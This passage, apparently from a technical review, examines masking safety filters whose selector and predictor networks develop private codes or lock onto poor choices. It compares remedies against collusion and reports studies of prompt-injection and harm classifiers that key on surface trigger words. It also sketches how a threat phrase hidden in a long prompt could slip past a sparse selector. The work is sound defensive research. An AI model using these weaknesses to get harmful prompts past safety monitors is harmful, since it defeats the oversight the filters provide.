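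Puli and colleagues found this pattern in text with Meta's language model Llama 3. They wrote short reviews that used one adjective for the writer's day and another for a film, and ended with either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". They asked the model for the sentiment about the film and the words that mattered, and told it to include every word on which it had based its selection. On more than 70 per cent of the reviews, it picked the adjective that applied to the film but left out the final sentence, which determined which adjective applied. For example, when a review called the day resplendent and the film hollow, the model picked "hollow" if the review ended with "that is it" and "resplendent" if it ended by reversing the adjectives.

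This is the closest evidence on prompts in which a late phrase reverses the meaning of what came before. Unlike in a masking filter, Llama 3 read the whole review and then reported its reasons, so no predictor depended on the selection. No selector and predictor were trained together, either. Replacing joint training would therefore remove the opportunity for collusion, but might not stop a selector from omitting control-flow tokens.

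Safety filters have a further difficulty with the "safe" verdict. Jacovi and Goldberg list a code called the default class, in which the selector signals one label by showing no evidence for any other. A selector for sentiment analysis could avoid this code, since positive reviews contain positive words it could show instead. But a harmless prompt often contains nothing that shows it is harmless. If a filter keeps 20 bland tokens out of 200, those tokens reveal little about the other 180, which could contain a threat. The predictor can be confident only because the selector would have kept a threat if there were one. This is encoding by Puli and colleagues' definition, and it would arise even in a filter that correctly picked out every dangerous phrase.

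## How training turns harmless tokens into evidence of harm

Joint training can produce a private code between the selector and the predictor without anyone designing it. Each network adjusts to what the other currently does, which can magnify a small accident in the selector's early choices until the predictor treats a meaningless token as strong evidence of harm.

### A comma that comes to mean harm

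Suppose half the prompts in a training set are harmful and every prompt contains one comma, so the comma doesn't indicate harm. Before training, the selector has random weights, and by chance it keeps the comma in 55 per cent of harmful prompts and 45 per cent of harmless ones. The predictor has not yet learned to use anything else in the kept tokens.

Of the prompts that reach the predictor with their comma, 55 per cent are harmful:

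$$P(\text{harmful}\mid\text{comma kept})=\frac{0.5\times0.55}{0.5\times0.55+0.5\times0.45}=0.55$$

When the comma is missing, the figure is 45 per cent. The predictor learns both numbers, and both are correct for the text it receives. On a harmful prompt, the selector's cross-entropy loss is −ln 0.55, or 0.60, if it keeps the comma, and −ln 0.45, or 0.80, if it masks the comma. On a harmless prompt, the two losses swap. Training therefore pushes the selector to keep the comma more often in harmful prompts and less often in harmless ones. The selector can tell them apart because it reads the whole prompt, including words it masks, such as "kill someone".

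As the selector's habit sharpens, the predictor's estimate rises, and so does the reward for sharpening the habit further:

| Comma kept in harmful prompts | Comma kept in harmless prompts | Estimated chance of harm when the comma is kept | Loss saved by following the habit | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.693 |
| 55% | 45% | 55% | 0.20 | 0.688 |
| 65% | 35% | 65% | 0.62 | 0.647 |
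| 80% | 20% | 80% | 1.39 | 0.500 |
| 95% | 5% | 95% | 2.94 | 0.199 |

Training does not push the selector in either direction at exactly 50 per cent, but any lean tends to grow. A selector with the opposite lean would have made the comma a sign of safety. The process can continue as long as the selector can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. It also occurs when harmful prompts are rare. If they make up 5 per cent of prompts, the initial lean raises the estimate to 6.0 per cent when the comma is kept and lowers it to 4.1 per cent when it is missing.

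In real training, a phrase like "kill someone" starts out far more informative than the comma. But the comma takes up one token and appears in many prompts, whereas real evidence of harm differs from prompt to prompt, so the predictor has to learn many phrases to use it. Whether training settles on the comma or the evidence can depend on which the predictor learns first.

### Correlations that the data never contained

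Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, give a general account of this process. They call a pattern $T$ trivial if it is independent of the label $Y$ in the original texts. Earlier work treated the selector's output as a fair sample of those texts, in which a trivial pattern would stay uninformative. But the predictor sees only what one particular selector $g$ passes on, and

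$$P(Y\mid T)=P(Y)\quad\text{does not imply}\quad P(Y\mid T,g)=P(Y)$$

Each training step updates the selector using both the kept pattern and the label, so the selector can link the two even if they were unrelated in the data. Later updates can strengthen the link. In one example, described in the paper as cherry-picked, the selector kept only a full stop from a review praising a beer's appearance, and the predictor correctly output "positive".

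To look for the effect, Liu and colleagues trained a selector to keep about 10 per cent of each text, with no reward for helping the predictor, so its selections were effectively random. A predictor trained on these fragments of beer-aroma reviews still reached about 95 per cent accuracy on the training set, close to that of a classifier that read the full reviews. The full-text classifier scored only about 58 per cent on the same fragments, which suggests that they contained little real sentiment.

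The experiment shows how readily a predictor learns to associate arbitrary fragments with labels, but it doesn't show the whole feedback loop. Training did not reward this selector for favouring one label, and the predictor's success did not extend to the validation set, so it had probably memorised coincidences. The 58 per cent may also understate the sentiment in the fragments, because the full-text classifier had never trained on such input.

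A second test adds an attacker, another selector trained to make the predictor give the wrong answer. If the predictor has learned that a kept comma means harm, the attacker can keep a comma from a harmless prompt and make the predictor label the prompt harmful. This will seldom work on a predictor that relies on real threats, because harmless prompts rarely contain them. The attacker succeeded very often against predictors trained on beer reviews with ordinary joint training. Some of those successes may have used real evidence, since a favourable review can contain a real complaint.

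The remedy trains the predictor to be undecided about whatever the attacker selects:

$$\min_{\theta_p} H_c\big([0.5,\,0.5],\,f_p(Z_A)\big)$$

Here $Z_A$ is the attacker's selection, $f_p$ the predictor and $H_c$ the cross-entropy. This might seem to punish real evidence that also occurs in the other class, such as "kill" in a question about a computer process. Liu and colleagues calculate where the predictor's confidence in a phrase would settle:

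$$1-\frac{P_2}{2(P_1+P_2)}$$

$P_1$ is the phrase's frequency in the class it indicates, and $P_2$ is its frequency in the other class. Confidence is at least 0.75 when $P_1 \geq P_2$. A comma that is equally common in both classes gets 0.75, so the remedy may not remove a trivial signal completely. But it makes the comma less rewarding than a phrase that rarely occurs in the other class, for which confidence approaches 1.

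With the remedy, the attack success rate fell to about 50 per cent, which is what an undecided predictor would produce. Better evidence for the remedy is that it improved the selections, raising the F1 score on all nine combinations of beer aspect and selection length. F1 combines precision and recall against human-marked evidence on a scale from 0 to 100. The gains ranged from 0.9 to 9.0 points, with the largest for appearance, where the score rose from 48.8 to 57.8. Each text result comes from a single random seed, so the smallest gains could be noise, but chance is unlikely to explain gains on all nine combinations. None of the datasets concerned safety.

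### How an early choice locks itself in

A poor selection can also survive without any private code. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* gives an example in which the selector can keep only one of two sentences. The loss is 1 if both networks settle on the more informative sentence and 2 if both settle on the less informative one. Once they have settled on the less informative sentence, the loss rises to 10 if only the selector switches, because the predictor has not been trained on the other sentence, and to 20 if only the predictor switches. Both networks therefore stay with the less informative sentence, which the paper calls interlocking.

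The shape of the loss causes this. For a fixed predictor, the expected loss is a straight-line function of the selector's probabilities. If the best predictor is used for each setting of those probabilities, the loss follows the lowest of many such lines. The result is a concave curve, high in the middle and lowest at the ends. The average loss in the comma table has this shape, peaking at 50 per cent and falling on either side. In the two-sentence case, the selector always keeps the good sentence at one end of the curve and always keeps the poor one at the other. A selector that starts near the wrong end may have to pass through higher losses to reach the right one.

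The paper induced interlocking deliberately by first training the predictor on only the opening sentence of each beer review, for 10, 15 or 20 passes through the data, then adding the selector and training the two together. Opening sentences usually describe the beer's appearance, but the ratings were for aroma or palate. Fewer than 1 per cent of the test reviews had their real evidence in the opening sentence.

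| Aspect | Passes on the opening sentence | Reviews where the selector chose it | F1 against human marks | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aroma | 10 | 14.5% | 61.5 | 82.6% |
| Aroma | 15 | 31.2% | 49.3 | 80.4% |
| Aroma | 20 | 80.5% | 11.0 | 76.8% |
| Palate | 10 | 63.9% | 5.5 | 77.3% |
| Palate | 15 | 83.1% | 1.3 | 77.1% |
| Palate | 20 | 100.0% | 0.6 | 75.6% |

The longer the predictor trained on the wrong sentence, the harder it became for the selector to switch to another. Accuracy was a poor indicator of this problem. For palate, it changed by less than two points while the selector went from choosing the opening sentence in about two thirds of reviews to choosing it in all of them.

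A second experiment involved no such head start. The experimenters put a comma or a full stop at the start of each review, matching the label in 70, 75 or 80 per cent of cases. Real evidence would have allowed higher accuracy than the punctuation alone. At 70 per cent, the selector for aroma chose the opening sentence in 12.6 per cent of reviews and reached an F1 score of 63.4. At 80 per cent, it chose that sentence in 99.9 per cent of reviews and F1 fell to 3.4, while accuracy fell only from 84.7 to 83.3 per cent. The selector for palate had already failed in the same way at 75 per cent.

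These starting conditions were artificial. In ordinary training on the same reviews, the selector chose a sentence about the beer overall for more than a fifth of the examples during the first seven passes. It mostly recovered, with final F1 scores of 65.9 for aroma and 51.0 for palate. A safety developer could recreate the harsher conditions by accident, for instance by first training a predictor on the opening lines of long prompts to save computing time, then adding a selector.

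### Three faults that produce the same symptom

A filter that keeps a comma and labels the prompt harmful could have any of three faults. It may have learned a shortcut that was in the training data before any selection took place. For example, if the harmful prompts came from a source that used more commas, a comma would predict harm in the full texts too, and a classifier with no selector could learn the same rule.

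Alternatively, commas could be equally common in harmful and harmless prompts, but the selector could keep them more often in the harmful ones. The comma would then predict the label in the masked texts but not in the originals. Liu and colleagues describe this kind of correlation, which the selection itself creates.

Which token is kept could also be irrelevant. In a position code, such as the first-word and last-word scheme in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, the verdict depends only on where the selector leaves a token. A position code can overlap with a selection-made correlation, because a filler that shows where the comma was also shows that the selector masked it.

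Both of those faults are encoding in Puli and colleagues' sense, but a data shortcut is not. If "kill" predicts harm in the data, a selection that keeps "kill" can meet the definition of a faithful selection for that data. It would accurately show a reviewer why the filter blocked a question about killing a computer process, even though the reason was a bad one.

### Trigger words in safety classifiers

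There is direct evidence that safety systems learn shortcuts from their training data. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five filters designed to detect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions to an AI system in its input. The study measured how often each filter rejected ordinary harmless prompts, 113 harmless prompts containing words common in attacks, and the same 113 prompts with those words removed.

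| Filter | Ordinary harmless prompts rejected | Harmless prompts with trigger words rejected | Same prompts without the trigger words |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The last two columns are the fairer comparison, because the ordinary prompts differ from the others in more than their trigger words. Removing those words lowered ProtectAIv2's rejection rate by about 30 percentage points and Deepset's by less than one. Deepset rejected most harmless prompts with or without them. Li and colleagues write that a trigger word raises refusals by 40 to 50 per cent across the defences they tested, but in their results the gap is that large only for ProtectAIv2 and LakeraGuard, and only in the comparison with ordinary prompts.

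*The Autonomy Tax* (2026) traces such shortcuts to the training data. Phrases like "ignore instructions" are frequent in the attack examples, while harmless examples with similar wording are scarce. Attacks also tend to come at the end of the input, so a model can learn to treat late text as an attack. Li and colleagues observed this in a version of Llama 3 trained with the defence StruQ. Given two harmless exam questions in one prompt, it refused the first question 6 per cent of the time and the second 90 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 and 4 per cent for the original model. This reliance on position looks like a position code, but the defended model had no selector, so it must have learned the dependence from its data.

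Filters for harmful requests have similar trouble. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) tested several on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts with alarming wording such as "how to kill a mosquito". Llama Guard 3 classified 94.8 per cent correctly, WildGuard 77.0 per cent and the smaller Granite Guardian only 27.9 per cent. When the experimenters revealed prompts a tenth at a time, many filters' harm ratings jumped from low to near-certain as soon as an alarming fragment appeared. An error analysis in *GLiGuard* (2026) found false alarms over innocent uses of "charge", "punish" and "burn it down", but attributed some of the apparent errors to debatable labels.

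Shortcuts don't have to depend on single words. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined language models that refused legitimate cybersecurity questions without a separate filter. Keyword features predicted those refusals barely better than chance, scoring 0.572 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A numerical representation of the whole prompt's meaning scored 0.827. The models seemed to react more to a topic close to harm than to particular words.

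None of these systems is a masking filter. A selector trained on similar data would probably learn to keep the same trigger words, but the results provide no evidence that it would also create its own correlations or use a position code.

### More data, larger networks and longer training

To remove a data shortcut, the developer needs examples in which the shortcut fails, because it will still hold in more examples of the same kind. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a pool of 155,769 harmless prompts written as counterparts to harmful ones. Each keeps the topic and, where possible, the alarming vocabulary, but changes the intent. More detailed labels may also help. Islam and Surdeanu found that training on word labels as well as verdicts in most cases produced fewer false alarms on harmless prompts with harmful-sounding words than training on verdicts alone.

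When selection creates the correlation, a larger dataset should make chance matches between fragments and labels rarer. But it won't correct a bias that comes from the selector's starting weights, since that bias can appear in any sample. More data also doesn't remove the incentive for a position code. Jethani and colleagues' proof concerns the best solution for the true distribution of texts, so it would hold with unlimited data. Extra examples might even make the code more reliable by helping the selector guess the label.

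Larger networks do not consistently reduce reliance on data shortcuts. In Lek and colleagues' tests, the Qwen3Guard filters improved on PHTest from 68.1 to 80.2 per cent as they grew from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. ShieldGemma scored 97.5 per cent at 2 billion, 89.8 at 9 billion and 98.0 at 27 billion. Its smallest and largest versions scored well partly because they flagged very little, since both did poorly on benchmarks that included harmful text.

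Both kinds of encoding require the selector to guess the label, and a more capable selector can guess better. Storek, Subbiah and McKeown (2023), in *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection*, compared two selectors built on the language model BERT, one with frozen weights and one with trainable weights. On film reviews, the trainable selector did worse (an F1 score of 27.6 against 30.0), although its results varied so much between runs that the difference is weak evidence. When they randomly replaced some unimportant words before the text reached the predictor, the trainable selector rose to 33.3 and overtook the frozen one. Greater capacity therefore seems to be a risk mainly when the selector is rewarded for choosing meaningless words.

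Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025) report a larger drop in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*. Replacing a small recurrent network with BERT lowered F1 on beer aroma from 41.8 to 32.0, but adding layers to the recurrent network raised F1 to 44.9. They attribute BERT's lower score to its final layers, which mix so much context into every token that evidence and filler become hard to tell apart.

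Their other tests suggest more than one fault. A BERT classifier trained on appearance ratings also predicted aroma and palate better than a recurrent classifier did, which points to correlations already in the data. In 47.7 per cent of test reviews, the BERT system answered correctly when its selection included at most a fifth of the marked evidence and at least 30 per cent of the selected tokens were punctuation or function words. Ordinary English often contains that proportion of such tokens. When they raised the minimum from 30 per cent to half, the share of reviews fell to 12.4 per cent, which is probably a better guide to how often the system relied on meaningless tokens.

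Longer training should not be expected to remove a shortcut in the data, since every pass repeats the same correlation. When selection creates the correlation, longer training gives the loop in the comma example more time to run. Storek and colleagues describe joint training as a repeated game in which the selector learns more of the predictor's quirks each round and can exploit them more effectively. Longer training can also help, as it did in the ordinary beer-review training, where the selector moved away from its early mistakes. But further training on the prediction loss will not correct a position code that already predicts every label, because that loss is already at its minimum.

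## Joint training with safeguards against collusion

A private code between the selector and predictor can lower the prediction loss as readily as real evidence can. Training both networks on the same task therefore requires changing the training rewards or the information each network receives. The methods below do this for masks that keep evidence. They would need changes to suit a mask that removes content, because its complement is supposed to contain the attack. They have been tested mainly on reviews, images and tables of numbers. One experiment involved hate speech, but none involved a masking safety filter.

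### A third network that reads the leftovers

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* adds a complement predictor, which tries to predict the label from the tokens that the selector left out. The selector has to help the ordinary predictor and defeat this one. It minimises

$$L_p+\lambda_g\max(L_p-L_c+h,\ 0)+\Omega(z)$$

where $L_p$ is the predictor's loss, $L_c$ is the complement predictor's loss, and $\Omega(z)$ stands for the penalties on length and switches. The middle term disappears once the complement predictor's loss exceeds the predictor's by the margin $h$.

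Suppose $h$ is 0.5, $\lambda_g$ is 1, and a selector signals its verdict on "How to kill someone?" to the predictor by keeping only "How". The predictor's loss is zero, but the complement still contains "kill someone", so the complement predictor's loss might be 0.05. The penalty is then 0 − 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.45. If the selector keeps "kill someone" instead, the predictor's loss might be 0.10 and the complement predictor's 0.69, the loss from guessing between two equally common classes. The penalty is then zero, and the total falls from 0.45 to 0.10, before the penalties on length and switches.

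The complement predictor is especially effective against position codes. If a filler marks the gaps, the complement shows the same mask in reverse, so both predictors can read any code in the positions. With $R$ for the kept text, $R^c$ for the complement and $Z$ for the mask, a selection that meets the comprehensiveness condition satisfies

$$I(Z;Y)\le I(R^c;Y)\le I(R;Y)-h$$

The information in the kept text equals the information from the mask plus the information the words add, so the words must add at least $h$. In a pure position code, the words add no information.

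The paper proves that a selection which is sufficient, comprehensive and compact is a global optimum of the new objective, provided the predictors are flexible enough. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a selection, or that one exists for every dataset.

The paper's experiments compared an ordinary selector with the label-aware one, which receives a predicted label before it chooses words. The two tasks were judging a beer's appearance from sentences about appearance alone and classifying the relation between two marked words in a sentence.

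| Selector | Beer accuracy, kept words | Beer accuracy, complement | Relation accuracy, kept words | Relation accuracy, complement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.4% | 74.6% | 73.5% | 36.8% |
| Ordinary, with complement control | 82.9% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 30.9% |
| Label-aware | 87.0% | 85.8% | 75.2% | 56.6% |
| Label-aware, with complement control | 85.3% | 73.6% | 76.2% | 29.1% |

Without complement control, the words that the label-aware selector omitted predicted the beer rating almost as well as the words it kept, and better than the words omitted by a random selection, which gave 83.1 per cent accuracy. Complement control lowered the model's accuracy by 1.7 points and cut the accuracy from the omitted words to 73.6 per cent. That is still well above the 51.3 per cent obtained when the selector kept every word, so the selection missed much of the evidence. The selections averaged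 only eight words, which may have been too few to hold it all.

On the full beer reviews, complement control raised the label-aware selector's precision from 68.37 to 85.67 per cent, while accuracy fell by about one point. The ordinary selector's precision barely changed, which suggests that complement control matters most when the selector can already predict the label well.

People also found the unselected text (the complement) less informative. When they read only the complement from the ordinary selector, they guessed the sentiment correctly 63.5 per cent of the time and said 43.5 per cent of the texts gave too little information. With the label-aware selector and complement control, the figures were 58.0 and 54.0 per cent. Because the selector changed too, complement control may not explain the whole difference.

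Complement control encourages the selector to keep anything that correlates with the label, including shortcuts in the data. In a sentence about working for a software company to pay off college loans, the selector kept "working" and "loans", although the two marked words, "software" and "company", were enough to establish the relation. A safety selector might keep the name of a nationality if it appeared more often in harmful training prompts.

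It can also miss an omitted control-flow token. In the earlier example of three coin flips, the third flip decides which of the other two matters, and the label matches the relevant flip 90 per cent of the time. If the selector shows only the relevant flip, the predictor has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the label. The complement contains the deciding flip and the irrelevant one, which together reveal nothing about the label, so its predictor has a full bit of uncertainty. The selection therefore passes with any margin up to 0.53 bits, even though it omits the flip that decided which of the others mattered.

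A version of complement control has already been used for a task close to content moderation. According to the paper, Carton and colleagues independently proposed a similar three-player method in 2018 to identify personal attacks in social media posts.

### A predictor that trains only on random masks

In the earlier comma example, the comma became a sign of harm because the predictor learned from the selector's habits. REAL-X, the method that Jethani and colleagues propose, removes this feedback. The predictor learns from masks that keep each token with a probability of one half, whatever the text contains:

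$$\max_{\theta_p}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{r\sim\text{Bernoulli}(0.5)}\big[\log f_p(y\mid x\odot r)\big]$$

The selector trains against this predictor and pays for every token it keeps:

$$\max_{\theta_s}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim g(x)}\big[\log f_p(y\mid x\odot s)-\lambda\lVert s\rVert_0\big]$$

Here $r$ is a random mask, $s$ is a mask from the selector $g$, $\lVert s\rVert_0$ is the number of tokens kept, and $f_p(y\mid\cdot)$ is the probability the predictor assigns to the true label. Random masks keep the comma equally often in harmful and harmless prompts, so the predictor's estimate stays at 50 per cent and favouring the comma does not help the selector. The builder can train both networks together or finish training the predictor first. Jethani and colleagues found that both schedules gave similar results.

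The same arrangement gives the selector a reason to keep control-flow tokens. One example is the prompt that describes a birthday poem and a threatening letter, then asks for only one of them. Random masks will sometimes keep "threatening letter" but hide the final sentence, both when the user wants the letter and when the user wants the poem. The predictor therefore learns to give an uncertain verdict when it sees those words alone, so the selector has to keep the final sentence to get a confident one.

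REAL-X kept the control-flow feature in 100 per cent of cases on all three synthetic datasets, while the jointly trained methods kept it in only 24 to 62 per cent. On handwritten digits, REAL-X's predictor reached 93.8 per cent accuracy, and a separate random-mask evaluator reached 86.7 per cent from the same selections. With that evaluator, the best jointly trained method reached only 56.9 per cent. The evaluator's training resembles that of REAL-X's predictor, which may favour REAL-X somewhat, but a difference of 30 points is too large to dismiss for that reason.

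A test with two radiologists supports the result. They ranked each method's selections for 50 chest X-rays by whether the selections gave enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best, and the next-best method had 2.29.

REAL-X tends to select more irrelevant features than the tightest joint methods, because its predictor has to handle random selections. The difference depends heavily on the settings. On one synthetic dataset, Jethani and colleagues found that 10.7 per cent of the features REAL-X selected were irrelevant. When they repeated that test, Ellinson and colleagues got 15 per cent and Oosterhuis and colleagues got 41.9 per cent.

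Very short selections are even harder. A random mask of a 200-token prompt keeps about 100 tokens and almost never as few as 20, so the predictor is not trained on selections as short as those a compact filter would send it. Ellinson and colleagues suspect this mismatch is why REAL-X lost accuracy quickly as they raised the penalty on length. A builder could vary the share of tokens kept from one training example to the next, so that some masks were sparse. These masks would still be independent of the text, so they could not teach the predictor a code. This remedy follows from how the method works, but the experiments described here all used a share of one half and did not test it.

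An operator would also need to interpret the scores differently. When the selector keeps only bland tokens from a long prompt, REAL-X's predictor should give a score near the overall share of unsafe prompts, but a jointly trained predictor that relies on the default-class code might give a score close to zero. A blocking threshold that works for one filter could therefore be wrong for the other.

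### Random values in place of a fixed filler

Hide&Seek, Ellinson and colleagues' own method, keeps joint training but tries to disguise the gaps. Instead of blanking out a feature, it mixes the original value with a random replacement:

$$\tilde{x}_j=m_jx_j+(1-m_j)\hat{x}_j$$

The mask value $m_j$ lies between 0 and 1, $x_j$ is the original value and $\hat{x}_j$ is the replacement. The objective is the usual prediction loss plus a penalty on the total mask. Because the mixture of $x_j$ and $\hat{x}_j$ changes smoothly with the mask, training can use ordinary gradients.

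The source of the replacements determines how well they hide the gaps. Ideally, each comes from the conditional distribution, which means from the values that would naturally occur alongside the kept ones:

$$\hat{x}_{\bar S}\sim p(X_{\bar S}\mid x_S)$$

For a fixed set $S$ of kept positions, the altered inputs then have exactly the same distribution as the originals. The predictor cannot distinguish replacements from original values, so it cannot use the pattern of gaps as a signal. Ellinson and colleagues conclude that leakage is impossible under this ideal scheme.

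The experiments use a simpler replacement method, which draws each replacement from that feature's overall distribution, regardless of the other features. This marginal sampling can produce combinations that never occur naturally, such as an enormous January credit card bill next to a tiny February one. A predictor that has learned how the features normally fit together could recognise the odd value as a replacement and recover part of the mask.

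Marginal sampling worked well on synthetic data. Hide&Seek found at least 97 per cent of the important features on all six datasets, and no more than 4 per cent of its selections were irrelevant. It kept the switch feature more than 99 per cent of the time, even when the features had a correlation of 0.9. A typical run took 5 seconds, compared with 76 seconds for REAL-X and 79 minutes for the jointly trained method INVASE. Hide&Seek did worse on real credit card records with artificial labels, where 28 to 39 per cent of the features it selected were irrelevant in the three tests with a switch feature.

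Much of Hide&Seek's success depended on its training schedule. The penalty on the mask starts near zero and grows with the square of training time, so the predictor learns the task before the selector has to keep fewer features. When the penalty rose linearly instead, the average F1 score for finding the right features dropped from 97.3 to 82.9.

Even perfect conditional sampling does not rule out every code, because a real selector chooses its positions after reading the text. Suppose half of all prompts are harmful, and that harmful and harmless prompts are both equally likely to end with a full stop or a question mark. In harmful prompts, the selector keeps a final full stop but masks a final question mark. In harmless prompts, it does the opposite. Each masked ending gets a random replacement, which is a full stop half the time. Harmful prompts then reach the predictor with a full stop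 75 per cent of the time, and harmless ones 25 per cent of the time. The predictor can therefore classify 75 per cent of prompts correctly from the final punctuation, without detecting which endings were replaced.

With a fixed filler, the selector could have made this code perfect by keeping the last token of every harmful prompt and masking it in every harmless one. Random replacement makes the code noisier, so training is more likely to favor real evidence over the code. Ellinson and colleagues tried to approximate conditional sampling with knockoffs, a statistical technique for generating stand-in features, and they acknowledge a related problem. The guarantee for knockoffs holds for a fixed set of positions but fails when the selector chooses the set from the data.

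Hide&Seek's experiments did not include text, where marginal sampling would not disguise the gaps well. If the selector kept only "kill someone", the predictor might receive "of invoice kill someone the". Modern language models learn which words fit together, so a predictor built on one could probably spot the replacements.

A language model could supply more natural replacements, but they might change the prompt's meaning. Given only "How to kill", it might continue with "someone" when the user had written "a mosquito". That may be tolerable for a classifier that sees many random versions during training. It would be unacceptable for a filter that passes the altered prompt to a protected language model, which would then answer a different question from the user's.

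The fractional mask can also mislead reviewers. Ellinson and colleagues count a feature as selected if its mask value exceeds 0.5, so a word with a value of 0.4 would appear masked even though 40 per cent of its numerical representation had reached the predictor.

### A selector that cannot see what it leaves out

Oosterhuis and colleagues found that a selector trained with REAL-X can still encode information in its choice of tokens. Random replacement also still allows a noisy code. In both methods, the selector sees the full text when it chooses. Oosterhuis and colleagues instead restrict what the selector sees, starting from two definitions.

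A selector has no label leakage if knowing that it made the selection adds nothing about the label beyond the values of the kept tokens:

$$p(y\mid x_S)=p(y\mid x_S,\ \text{selector chose }S)$$

It has no feature leakage if the choice also adds nothing about the hidden tokens:

$$p(x_{\bar S}\mid x_S)=p(x_{\bar S}\mid x_S,\ \text{selector chose }S)$$

The condition on the label is essentially that there is no encoding, as Puli and colleagues define the term. The condition on hidden tokens is an additional requirement.

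In a small example from the paper, the input is two independent bits and the label is their sum. The selector keeps the first bit when both are 1, keeps the second when exactly one is 1, and keeps nothing when both are 0. On its own, a first bit of 1 is consistent with a sum of 1 or 2. But this selector shows the first bit only when the sum is 2, so a predictor that knows the scheme can always recover both bits and the label, even though it sees less than one bit on average.

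Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector avoids both kinds of leakage if and only if the probability of each selection depends solely on the values it keeps:

$$p(S\mid x)=p(S\mid x_S)$$

This excludes some selectors that look harmless. Suppose a filter keeps only the phrase "kill someone" wherever it occurs. An empty selection reveals that the phrase is absent, which is information about hidden tokens.

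Their practical method, SUWR (sequential unmasking without reversion), begins with every token hidden. At each step, the selector sees only the tokens it has already revealed and decides whether to stop. If it continues, it picks more tokens to reveal, and it can never hide a token again. The values that remain hidden at the end have not influenced any decision, so the selection cannot convey them. The selector and predictor can still train together on a loss that averages over the possible stopping points:

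$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}p_{\text{stop}}(t)\big[L(f(x\odot h^t),y)+\lambda\lVert h^t\rVert\big]$$

Here $h^t$ is the mask after $t$ steps, $p_{\text{stop}}(t)$ is the probability of stopping there, and $T$ is the maximum number of steps.

On the synthetic datasets with a control-flow feature, SUWR always selected that feature and consistently chose it first. It found at least 97 per cent of the relevant features. On the dataset where 41.9 per cent of the features REAL-X selected were irrelevant, the figure for SUWR was 20.0 per cent. SUWR also predicted the label better there, scoring 0.810 against 0.748 for REAL-X, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A predictor given exactly the right features scored 0.818.

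A drawback of SUWR is that it must choose its first token before seeing any of the input. This is manageable in tabular data, because the control-flow feature is always in the same column and the selector can learn to start there. In a prompt, the phrase that reverses a request might appear anywhere, so the selector has no fixed position to learn.

Suppose an attacker hides "kill someone" at a random place in a 200-token prompt, surrounded by text that gives no hint of where it is. The phrase could start at any of 199 positions. A selector that reveals 20 tokens can check at most 40 of them, because each revealed token could be either word of the phrase. It would therefore find part of the phrase at most about 20 per cent of the time.

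A safety filter has to search the whole prompt, so a selector that reports only what it found also reveals something about what it did not find. Better training cannot solve this problem. For a short selection from free text, the builder must accept some feature leakage or let many threats through. SUWR also needs a pass through the selector at every step, which would slow a filter built on a large model. Revealing several tokens at a time would reduce the delay. Oosterhuis and colleagues did something similar for images by revealing patches of nine pixels.

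### Noise injection, class-wise games and genetic search

Storek and colleagues' noise injection method leaves the prediction loss largely unchanged but randomly replaces some of the kept words during training to disrupt signaling between the networks. Words that are common across the dataset are the most likely to be replaced. If the selector uses a comma as a signal, that comma is often replaced before it reaches the predictor, so the predictor cannot learn to rely on it.

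On the reading-comprehension set MultiRC, this raised F1 against human-marked evidence from 19.3 to 23.8 without lowering accuracy. On the fact-checking set FEVER, F1 rose from 36.7 to 39.5, but accuracy fell from 82.1 to 78.2 per cent. The best noise level differed between datasets, and too much noise made the selections worse than using no noise.

The method is easy to add to an existing system, but it changes only the words, so a code based on positions could survive. It also teaches the selector to avoid common words even when they matter. In one film review, the trained selector dropped the word "film" from the relevant phrase. A safety filter could drop "not", "only" or "first" in the same way, and those words often determine what a request means.

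Chang and colleagues train competing selectors for each class. In a safety filter, one selector would look for signs of harm in harmful prompts, while a rival tried to make harmless prompts look harmful. A discriminator would read each selection and guess which selector produced it. If the first selector kept a comma, the rival could keep one too, and the discriminator would learn nothing. The rival cannot copy "kill someone" as easily because few harmless prompts contain it. Its best strategy is to show each word $i$ with probability

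$$\min\{p_{\text{first}}(i),\ p(X_i=1\mid\text{harmless})\}$$

where $p_{\text{first}}(i)$ is how often the first selector shows the word in harmful prompts. The first selector therefore does best with words that are much more common in harmful prompts than in harmless ones. The proof treats a text as an unordered collection of words that occur independently, so it doesn't cover phrases that reverse a request.

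On Amazon book reviews, F1 rose from 29.5 with Lei and colleagues' method to 43.6. On beer reviews, it rose from 56.2 to 59.9 for appearance but fell from 57.3 to 40.1 for aroma. Chang and colleagues suggest that the aroma evidence often mixed praise with criticism. For a safety filter, the main advantage would be that reviewers could see the evidence on both sides of a verdict. The weakness is that many harmless prompts contain no positive evidence of safety.

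A further method tackles selectors that become stuck on a poor choice. Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024), in *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, present GenSPP, which keeps a population of selectors and trains a new predictor from scratch for each one. It mixes and randomly alters the better selectors to produce the next generation. The search aims for

$$\min_{\theta_s}\Omega(z)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\min_{\theta_p}L(\theta_s,\theta_p)\le l+\epsilon$$

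where $l$ is the loss of a predictor that reads the full text and $\epsilon$ is a tolerance. No predictor carries over habits from an earlier selector, so the networks cannot lock each other into a bad choice.

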